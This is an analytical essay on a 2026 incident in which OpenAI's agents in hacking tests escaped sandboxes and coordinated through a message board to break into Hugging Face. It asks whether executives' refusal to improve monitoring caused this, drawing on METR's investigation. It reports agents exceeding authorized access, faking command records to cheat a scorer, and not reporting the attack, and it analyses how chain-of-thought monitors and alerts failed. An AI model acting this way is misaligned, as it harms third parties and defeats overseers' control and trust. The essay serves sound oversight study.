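OpenAI's decisions about releases are better evidence against the claim that it always puts the launch date first. It slowed the release of Astra in August and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave his own account of delayed launches in September. On September 28, the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised a safety concern, nearly the opposite of what the two employees described.

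On the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that a company should have to document its safety measures before continuing any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a requirement would have helped the two employees, because someone would have had to write down why the monitoring was good enough, and the need to release on time would not have been an acceptable justification. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

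The new measures have not always worked, either. In the week before the Times report, OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had bypassed recently introduced safeguards and accessed the internet. The company then found earlier cases of unauthorized internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. It paused the training of its most advanced models and started a broad review. So two months after the intrusion, OpenAI was quicker to stop work when it found a problem, but it was still missing some of what its models did.

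If OpenAI's account is right, the executives misjudged their priorities while building up a system of precautions, and the company should be judged largely on how well it has repaired the damage. That may be a fair way to judge OpenAI today, but it doesn't work for the reply, because the company's actions in August can't show what its executives believed in the spring. Successful repairs may even count against the executives, because they would show that the work was possible.

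### The argument that competition makes any leading lab behave this way

Will DePue, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote on X that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He said moving fast matters more to them than being secure even from America's greatest adversaries. Reuters quoted the post in its November story. DePue was writing about the theft of technology, so his post is not evidence of how OpenAI monitored its tests, but his argument applies to monitoring too. Leaders who won't slow down to protect their own company's secrets are even less likely to slow down for a danger that falls mostly on other companies, such as Hugging Face.

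On this view, a lab that delays a model loses customers to rivals that release first. It then has less money for the computing power its next model needs, so a short delay can become a lasting disadvantage. Reuters also noted that extra security could complicate the huge stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. An executive who insisted on careful testing might let a less careful company take the lead, and might also lose the job. Replacing the management, as Marcus wants, would then change very little.

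Anthropic's conduct gives this argument some support. In February, the company withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios quoted part of the reasoning, which concerned what would happen if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place and the others didn't. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that some of their models escaped from test environments.

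OpenAI has made a version of the argument itself. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for leading labs to act together to keep safety in step with capabilities, and for government measures that "shift incentives". Many OpenAI employees seem to agree. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*.

The argument is also convenient for the companies, because a lab that blames its incentives can keep racing while it waits for somebody else to change the rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a New York politician who said tech companies have a long history of asking for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. The argument may still be right, but what a lab does when it could slow down alone is better evidence of its intentions than its policy papers.

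OpenAI did slow down alone, at least somewhat, when it delayed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals were still competing with it. So competition puts a company that delays at a disadvantage, but it doesn't make delay impossible. The intrusion probably did change the incentives, as a defender of the argument could reply, because after July another escape would have hurt OpenAI more than a late release. But the executives could have made the same calculation in the spring if they had taken the warning as seriously as they later took the break-in.

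Competition gives executives a strong reason not to postpone a launch, but a weaker reason to leave a test without proper monitoring, because monitoring a test is much less of a burden than stopping it. The internal research model also had no launch date. Competition could still have mattered there, since labs also race to do research, but the reason the executives reportedly gave was about releasing models on time.

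According to 凤凰网, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told the Times that the trouble was in a sense specific to OpenAI, because its security measures seem to be terrible and its sloppy training gave the models a tendency to behave this way. He added that the other AI companies are not much better.

Kokotajlo's two statements are compatible, because competition could make every leading lab careless and OpenAI could still be more careless than the rest. If so, competition doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI and its rivals, and OpenAI's executives have to answer for that difference. Its size is hard to judge. The Times reported that OpenAI had the most known cases of worrying behavior by its models, but a company that looks harder or discloses more will also have more known cases.

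The competition argument moves some, but not all, of the responsibility from the executives to governments, investors and the industry as a whole. People who say they had no choice should at least be able to show that they looked for one, for example by asking what better monitoring would have required. The argument is also compatible with much of what Marcus says. An executive can knowingly prioritize a release date over safety because of competition, and both Marcus and OpenAI want governments to step in, though Marcus wants this because he doesn't trust the company.

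### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations part on three questions that further evidence could help to answer.

One question is whether the tests lacked monitoring, and whether monitoring would have made a difference. If good monitoring would have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, the executives' refusal was a harmful mistake, whatever their reasons. Otherwise, the executives may still have been reckless, but their reply did not cause the intrusion.

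Whether the emails were part of a pattern also matters. A single refusal could be the kind of misjudgment OpenAI's account allows for. Repeated refusals at OpenAI would support the explanation given by the employees and Marcus, while similar refusals at Anthropic, Google and Meta would support DePue's.

The last question is whether OpenAI's staff can raise a warning and be heard. OpenAI can point to its internal channels and to the researchers whose concerns stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The two employees reached top executives but say they changed nothing. Korbak and two colleagues wrote that staff had been able to disagree openly until OpenAI fired the three of them, and that their former coworkers were now afraid to speak.

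## Whether the tests were unmonitored, and whether monitoring would have prevented the intrusion

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring covered the research network during its July hacking tests, but such tools have trouble telling a hacking test from a real attack. OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. This is consistent with the employees' reported complaint that the monitoring was inadequate.

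Whether better monitoring would have protected Hugging Face is a harder question, because watching an agent does not stop it. Four things have to happen:

1. Software or people watch what the agents do or write.
2. Someone or something raises an alert.
3. The alert reaches a person with the authority to stop the run.
4. That person stops it.

Monitoring stops the agents only if a system watches them, it raises an alert, the alert reaches the right team, and the manager who reads it halts the run. Chain-of-thought monitors help with the first two steps but can't do much about the last two.

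### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 ends with a list of events, most timed to the minute, so the delays can be calculated. The last column of the table counts from July 11, when agents first took data from a Hugging Face server.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What held and what failed | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents start leaving one another messages in Artifactory | No recorded alert for two weeks | 60 before |
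| Around May 26 | A team notices the messages and unauthorized internet access | Watching held, but the news did not reach the leaders who later needed it | 46 before |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a hacking test | Watching and the alert held, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | 14 before |
| July 4 and 5 | Artifactory goes down, and a second alert follows | All four steps held for the damage to Artifactory, but leaders did not know about the messages | 7 and 6 before |
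| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | The stop ended after about two days | 4 before |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Watching failed, and OpenAI reports no alert | 0 |
| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert, and OpenAI stops the tests | All four steps held, but too late | 8 after |

The messages began in training runs, before any of the hacking tests in the table. On May 12 an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it, and by the next day others were finding such notes. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors already covered many of its most advanced training runs, but the company has not said whether they covered these. Either the monitors missed the notes, nobody followed up, or the gap in monitoring extended beyond the tests to these training runs.

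Monitoring did work around May 26, when a team noticed both the message board and the internet access. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team noticed or whom it told. That same day, agents found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens and used them to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, but the agents were already using another company's service without authorization. The next alert in OpenAI's record came 32 days later.

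During those weeks, the internal research model that did most of the break-in was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply. If OpenAI had closed the board in May, the July agents might have been less likely to build a new one.

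The June 27 alert was about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

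OpenAI's word "advised" suggests that someone else made the decision, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff made it themselves. If they did, the alert may never have reached a manager, which would be a failure of escalation. If they only gave advice, someone with more authority may have accepted it, which would be more like what the two employees described, a warning that was received but led to no change.

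The staff had some excuse, because a port sweep is roughly what one expects in a hacking test. But no ExploitGym task required agents to talk to one another or to use a package service to get around the network. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for not giving the staff's reasons. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the decision had anything to do with the pressure to finish tests on time that the executives reportedly expressed in their reply.

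The response to the outage was better once it began. Artifactory went down late on July 4, but OpenAI didn't open a security incident until 19:50 UTC on July 5, and it doesn't explain why this took most of a day. Responders then found an unauthorized administrator account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline and had a rebuilt version running in under five and a half hours.

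But they treated the problem as a security flaw and fixed the flaw. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, which OpenAI's responders had identified eight days earlier and another team had seen in May. This is the clearest failure to escalate in the record. Anyone who knew about the board would have had to ask why agents were seeking administrator rights and whether they would look for another way to get them.

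OpenAI then approved a restart on July 7, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Neither METR nor OpenAI says who approved it or what that person knew. The earliest runs that METR reviewed began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. The repairs held for about three hours of testing, and by 00:06 agents were on the internet again.

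OpenAI's account includes no alerts from then until July 19. During those eleven and a half days, agents built a new message board, took over an application at Modal and broke into Hugging Face. The security tools that had detected a port sweep in June either missed all of this or produced alerts that OpenAI has not reported.

No alert came until 12:03 UTC on July 19, and it was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs more than five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store and created a new administrator account.

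OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23, but it then found another version in use and shut that down on July 29. The company has since been building tools to find and halt tests quickly, so even a manager who wanted to stop everything at once on July 19 probably couldn't have.

### What METR and Redwood Research were able to check

Almost everything in this chronology comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people read it. The main outside check is an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

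METR's access was unusually deep but limited in scope. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR took no payment, though it used free computing credits. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

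A September 9 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. METR's description of the transcripts is similar. But OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

METR's report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did but weak evidence about what OpenAI's staff did. Its account of the main events omits the June 27 alert, skipping from June 26 to the July 4 outage, even though June 27 falls within the agreed period. OpenAI had assured METR that it was not missing any critical steps in those days. This may be fair if only the agents' steps count, but the decision on June 27 is critical to explaining why nobody stopped them.

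METR also reports that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, in the middle of the break-in. This may bear on what OpenAI noticed in July. The eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down, but doesn't know what it was.

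The runs probably ended for a reason unrelated to the attack, rather than because someone at OpenAI noticed it and stopped them. OpenAI dates its discovery of the attack to July 19, and it would have every reason to mention an earlier intervention. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. The break-in therefore seems to have ended partly by luck and partly because of Hugging Face's own defenses.

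METR also found between three and six agents that had considered telling a human about the hacking, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything. The agents that declined to join the attack therefore gave OpenAI no warning, and the company could know what its agents were doing only by watching them.

### OpenAI's test of its product safeguards

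OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It gives three kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

The weakest evidence that monitoring would have prevented the intrusion concerns the hacking classifiers. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged what the agents wrote while working on ExploitGym. But ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged an agent that stuck to its task. METR thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but it did not investigate this.

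OpenAI compared two setups when it found that attacks outside the task could become a hundred times rarer. One used the short, generic instructions it gives research models in tests, and the other used the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product.

That is a large effect, but OpenAI's phrase "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. The company gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. The experiments probably didn't include the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI stopped all use of that model by July 25 and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could no longer access it. Unless OpenAI ran the experiments within days of discovering the incident, it must have used other models.

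At this scale, even a hundredfold reduction might have left a problem. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and 1% of that is seven. This calculation is crude because most agents joined after finding the message board. If fewer agents had been looking for a way out, there might never have been a board, although a single agent started the main one.

The most useful evidence comes from auto-review, the Codex feature in which a second model checks commands that need elevated permissions. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

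OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tried or how often the reviewer raises false alarms. A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after the reviewer blocked them, and these agents rarely gave up. But the reviewer wouldn't have needed to catch every action, because one early alert is enough if somebody acts on it. A reviewer that catches most dangerous steps will very likely flag an agent that takes dozens of them.

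OpenAI can argue from these results that the tests were an unusual setting and that its customers have protections the July agents lacked. The two employees can argue that the company already had a tool that would have detected the attack and had not used it on the tests. Both are right, but only the employees' argument is relevant to their complaint, since nobody had accused OpenAI of leaving its customers' products unprotected.

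The need to measure a model's full ability explains why OpenAI left out the classifiers. It also partly explains why OpenAI left out the Codex instructions, since a model told to be careful may not do all it can. But OpenAI could have run auto-review as a monitor that alerted a person without blocking any commands. OpenAI's August rule requiring monitoring on such tests suggests this is practical.

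### Whether chain-of-thought monitoring would have stopped the break-in

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the agents' early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so the page to responders would have gone out by early on July 10 at the latest. Responders could then have stopped the runs before 09:41 that day, when an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that the others went on to use.

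The claim may not cover Modal's customer. Agents broke into the customer's application at 08:30 on July 9, about 44 hours before they reached Hugging Face's server, and "more than a day" could mean more or less than 44 hours.

The agents were probably easy to catch. They wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found many others that recognized the attack was out of bounds. The agents worked hard to fake the records of their actions, because they thought an automated scorer would check them, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. METR found only weak and very rare signs that they were trying to hide from humans.

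The number of agents also made detection more likely. Within six hours of the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted there, about two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If a monitor noticed only one such agent in twenty, its chance of missing all 76 would be 0.95 to the power of 76, or about 2%. The real figure would be higher, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and a monitor that misses one may miss the rest for the same reason. Still, even a poor monitor would probably have noticed at least one of them if OpenAI had switched it on.

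The claim has weaknesses, though. It describes the system OpenAI had in August, but the employees wrote in the spring or earlier. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behavior in retrospective reviews. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident that had guided them. The company gives no false alarm rate, which matters when tens of thousands of agents have all been assigned to hack something.

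METR's experience is another reason for caution. Its investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. A monitor has a narrower job than an investigator, but one built on a similar model could be misled just as easily.

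Agents had also begun to falsify some of the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts came from a different log. But the fakes METR found were small experiments, and the same transcripts showed the agents preparing them.

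The biggest weakness in the argument that monitoring would have prevented the intrusion is that OpenAI says only that it would have paged staff. On June 27, staff had an alert and knew that agents were using a message board to move through the network, but they let the run continue. They might have done the same after a page on July 9. OpenAI did not have its 30-minute rule for pausing a run until August.

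However, a better alert can change the response. The June alert showed a port sweep, which staff could attribute to an agent doing its job. An alert that quoted an agent planning to use someone else's credentials on another company's servers would have been much harder to dismiss. Staff would also have seen it only days after agents had caused an outage. So the case for monitoring doesn't depend entirely on the new rule.

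The case of the long-running model that OpenAI paused is some evidence that monitoring could have helped. OpenAI said it was able to identify the problems and cut off access because the model's use was "limited and monitored."

Chain-of-thought monitoring and the 30-minute rule together would very probably have protected Hugging Face. Monitoring alone, with staff responding as they did in June, probably would have too, but that is much less certain.

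### How far the record supports the employees

The employees were right about the July tests. OpenAI has admitted that its best tool for noticing this behavior did not run, and its own analysis suggests that the tool would have noticed it. The evidence is indirect for the spring tests, which the employees were presumably describing. OpenAI lists chain-of-thought monitoring of tests among the changes it made after the incident, so this monitoring was probably missing when the employees wrote and still missing in July.

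But poor monitoring doesn't explain why the agents still had a message board in late June, or why the tests resumed on July 7 without anyone in charge knowing. People at OpenAI had seen the trouble by then. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, emphasizes the failure to act on what they had seen, though it also points to significant gaps in monitoring. Its headline fits the period up to July 7 well but the following eleven days badly, because there was no alert to respond to in those days.

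OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much it blames itself for the earlier period. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary post the same day it wrote that they "should have". The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than both, since OpenAI did not say that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in. Stopping the June run would not have fixed the flaw that agents used on July 8, which nobody knew about, but it might have led OpenAI to keep the tests paused for longer or to watch them more closely when they resumed.

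The employees had raised the monitoring problem with executives who could have fixed both the monitoring and the response to alerts. Someone who asked in the spring what would happen if a test went wrong might have discovered that OpenAI had no clear rule for stopping one. This weakens a possible excuse for the executives, that better monitoring would have been pointless while staff were not acting on alerts.

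The complaint still had some merit in the autumn. After an outside stress test in October, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. It also reported weaknesses that OpenAI says it has since fixed.

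## Whether the emails were part of a pattern, at OpenAI or across the industry

The Times presented the emails as one example of a wider habit. In the English paragraphs that Business Standard carried, employees and independent security researchers describe a pattern of OpenAI not prioritizing security, both when testing models and elsewhere in the company. These people felt that the company had dismissed their concerns, and "security" covers several quite different kinds of work.

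Containing models under test, protecting company secrets and protecting users' data are different tasks, and a company can do one well and another badly. The employees' emails were probably about containing models, which means keeping agents inside their sandboxes and noticing when they get out. Most of the other cases behind the claim of a pattern concern keeping spies, criminals and disloyal staff away from code, research and internal messages, or keeping strangers out of people's ChatGPT conversations.

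### Hacktron and the staff messages

In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with help from Anthropic's Claude models. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) traces the route, which started with a bug in OpenAI's community forum. The researchers combined two critical flaws to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and one employee's Codex environment then gave them access to the company's internal code repository. This took less than 72 hours. They opened one harmless pull request (a proposed change to the code) and stopped without reading the source code.

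People can connect other services to ChatGPT and Codex, so the researchers thought they could in theory also have reached email and Slack, the app OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron told the Times, in 凤凰网's translation, that the flaw could have given him full access to the staff's Slack messages. He asked why a company would run its "Manhattan Project" on Slack.

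OpenAI at first disputed the researchers' method. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was sad, or pathetic, that they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw. The Chinese translation of his message uses *kebei*, which can mean either, so his original English may have been milder or harsher. The Times viewed the correspondence. Stuckey later apologized, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, thanked them for getting in touch and sharing their findings.

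Stuckey may have had a point about the method. Companies that run a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, usually want them to stop once they have shown that a flaw is real. Hacktron went further, through employees' accounts and into the company's code. But those extra steps also showed how serious the problem was, because a bug in a discussion forum would have looked minor if nobody had shown that it led to the source code.

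Hacktron's payment was small by OpenAI's standards. It received $6,500 for finding a route to the company's internal code and possibly its staff's messages, which was 6.5% of the maximum reward. OpenAI had raised that maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

### Objective-See and users' chats

In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a security flaw. An attacker who had already compromised someone's device could use the flaw to read all of that person's ChatGPT conversations and interact with their browser session without their knowledge.

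Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the foundation, told the Times that his team reported the flaw through the official bug bounty program, where the report stalled. The report reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, all of whom responded promptly. OpenAI paid the team $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious flaw. He said the company had fixed the flaw and acknowledged it in public release notes, without giving details. He thought a company with security at its core would have had a more mature process.

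Pusateri's general statement that OpenAI acts immediately on flaws reported by outside researchers is hard to reconcile with the delay, unless it means immediately after a report reaches an engineer. The $500 payment is easier to defend. Companies often pay little for flaws that require an already compromised device, because an attacker with that access can usually do a lot of damage without them. The payment was also above the $200 minimum that Fortune (2023) reported when the program began.

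Other technology companies also handle bug reports badly. In *My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories*, Rogers (2025) wrote that it is generally impossible to get a human response from them except through a bounty program, and that dealing with those programs had confirmed his very low opinion of them. He had also spent two years handling bug reports for the browser company Opera. One researcher's complaints don't establish how common the problem is, but they make it plausible that Wardle's report would have stalled at many other companies too.

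### What Reuters' sources described

In the Reuters investigation of November 3, five people described warnings to top leaders and the board that were closer to the emails and fairly specific. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where some employees feared that a determined outsider could find crucial information. AsiaOne's version of the story also mentions a lack of regular security reviews.

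OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all of its code or the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed. These arrangements would have limited how much an intruder could take, but OpenAI was mostly describing the present, and its staff had been complaining for years.

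Events have partly supported the staff's concerns. Early in 2023, someone broke into an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology and stole details of the technology's design. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, and that the intruder was not believed to have reached customer data, training data or algorithms. In July 2026, Hacktron's researchers got into the shared repository the staff had complained about. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search through that much code.

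A suspected spying case prompted the Reuters story. In October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Several former employees told Reuters that they weren't surprised, but Elana Widmann, speaking for OpenAI, said the company's recent actions showed its security program "doing its job". OpenAI did find the device, which partly supports her claim.

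OpenAI announced its latest round of security work with outside researchers the day before the Reuters story appeared, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so OpenAI may have timed the announcement to soften the story. But one of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had moved engineers to security work in August, so the work itself was not a response to the article.

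### Which of these cases resemble the emails

The earlier staff complaints about model testing most closely resemble the emails, though they add little independent evidence because the Times probably heard about them from the same two employees. The messages about security software may come from other staff, but they concern a different problem.

The complaints in the Reuters story are the next closest, since insiders also took them to the company's leaders. But those staff only had the impression that management put competition first, whereas the executives in the Times's account gave the release schedule as their reason. The staff in the Reuters story were also worried about intruders, while the two employees who wrote the emails were worried about what models did during tests.

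Hacktron's report resembles the emails mainly in how it was received. It annoyed a senior executive, but he apologized and the company paid, and nobody is reported to have mentioned a release date. Objective-See's case hardly resembles the emails at all. The employees' warning reached the top of the company and, by their account, went no further, while Wardle's report stalled at the bottom and progressed as soon as it reached people near the top. If anything, Objective-See's case counts slightly in Stuckey's favor.

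The different kinds of security overlap in practice. An agent that gets out of its sandbox is in much the same position as an intruder already inside the network, and it benefits from the same careless access rules. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of passwords and keys from an internal store. Staff had complained that too many people had access to too much, and although they were thinking of spies, the same problem may also have helped agents spread.

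The cases support the claim that OpenAI was often slow or defensive when people raised security problems, most clearly when the problems concerned protecting its secrets. They give much less support to the narrower claim that executives repeatedly refused to monitor tests properly, for which the two employees the Times cited are still almost the only sources.

### Whether other labs had the same problem

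Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. According to 凤凰网's version of the Times report, their most advanced systems escaped from test environments and attacked other computer systems on their own, without the companies' knowledge. By August, The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as under pressure to explain their models' hacking.

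OpenAI still stands out, because the Times counted about a dozen incidents in which its systems broke into organizations or tried to, and experts told the paper that some of OpenAI's cases were among the most disturbing in the industry. This fits Daniel Kokotajlo's view that OpenAI is somewhat worse than its rivals. The real totals are probably far higher for all the companies. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both investigating incidents on that scale, though a count that large presumably includes many minor ones.

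METR had warned about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. In the spring it studied their most capable internal models, using nonpublic information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack through a message board, and nobody at the company was aware of it.

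This warning makes the employees' worry look reasonable at the time, because outside specialists who had inspected the models were worried about something similar. It also suggests that executives at OpenAI's competitors had notice of the danger too, since METR's conclusion applied to those companies as well.

On September 30, the day after the Times report, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), the written version, covers the Hugging Face intrusion, patterns in agent risks across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he said at the hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in its hacking test. About 1,200 of them joined the message board, and about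 700, or 7% of the total, attacked Hugging Face.

Painter told the senators that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on the test and hide it. If he is right, a better sandbox would have dealt with only part of the problem, because the agents' underlying aim was to get credit for tasks they hadn't solved. Other labs also reward their models for passing tests during training, so they risk teaching their models to cheat too.

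Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models, told the same hearing that models' capabilities were improving faster than the tools to monitor and control them. He recommended that the whole industry strengthen monitoring during training, testing and deployment. The two OpenAI employees had reportedly asked for something similar at their company.

*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how great the risk of losing control of AI was at a New York City Council hearing on October 5. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had already concluded that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent another escape.

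*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, is the best evidence about staff at another lab. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which the sources described as difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

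OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic had delayed the early training of one recent model to do more security work. Its point about internal models is relevant to OpenAI's emails because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was one OpenAI never meant to release.

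The Axios report suggests that distrust of executives is not confined to OpenAI, but it is limited evidence of a pattern. It does not separate OpenAI's employees from Anthropic's, so it is unclear how much of the distrust comes from each company. The sources mostly described what they feared executives would do, and none is reported to have asked Anthropic's leaders for better monitoring of a test and been told that the release date came first. They also spoke four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, when anyone at an AI company had good reason to worry about containment.

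The labs clearly face the same danger, and their employees seem to have some of the same fears. There is no comparable evidence that executives at Google, Meta or Anthropic turned down a warning like the one at OpenAI. Will DePue argues that competition pushes all of these leaders toward speed, and if he is right, we would expect that some did. Such refusals could easily have stayed private, since even OpenAI's came to light only because of a very public disaster and two employees willing to talk to reporters.

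### How much an earlier warning proves

After a disaster, reporters look for people who predicted it, and in a large organization they usually find some. They rarely write about warnings that proved wrong. OpenAI's executives may have received many emails that year predicting trouble with tests, office locks or customer data, most of them wrong. If so, singling out the emails that proved right makes the executives look more foolish than they were.

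Suppose 1,000 people at a careful company each have a 1% chance of emailing an executive about a security problem in a given year. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. After a security disaster, a reporter could therefore almost certainly find an earlier warning about security even at a well-run company, so finding one would be very little evidence that the company was careless.

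The result changes if the warning has to be about a particular subject. Suppose only 50 people know enough about the tests to complain about the monitoring, and each has a 1% chance of doing so at a careful lab but a 5% chance at a careless one. The chance of at least one complaint is then about 40% at the careful lab and 92% at the careless one. One complaint is therefore modest evidence of carelessness, since it is 2.3 times as likely at the careless lab. Two are stronger evidence, because the chance of at least two complaints is about 9% at the careful lab and 72% at the careless one, or eight times as high.

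Repeated, specific warnings on one subject are the best reply to the worry about hindsight. They are much stronger evidence than a single vague warning, provided that the people who gave them reached their conclusions separately. If two colleagues discuss a problem and then both write to their boss, their two emails are little more evidence than one would be.

The emails were about a specific subject, the monitoring of new models during tests, and that monitoring did turn out to have a serious gap. But as far as the Times reported, the two employees who wrote them did not predict agents working together or attacking another company. It is also unclear whether they wrote independently. METR's warning from the spring helps with the question of independence, because METR is a separate organization and put its conclusion in writing before the intrusion.

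Hindsight is a bigger problem for the Reuters story. Its sources described complaints going back at least four years, and they did so after the discovery of a recording device had made those complaints look justified. The 2023 theft and Hacktron's break-in partly offset this problem, since both showed that outsiders could get in.

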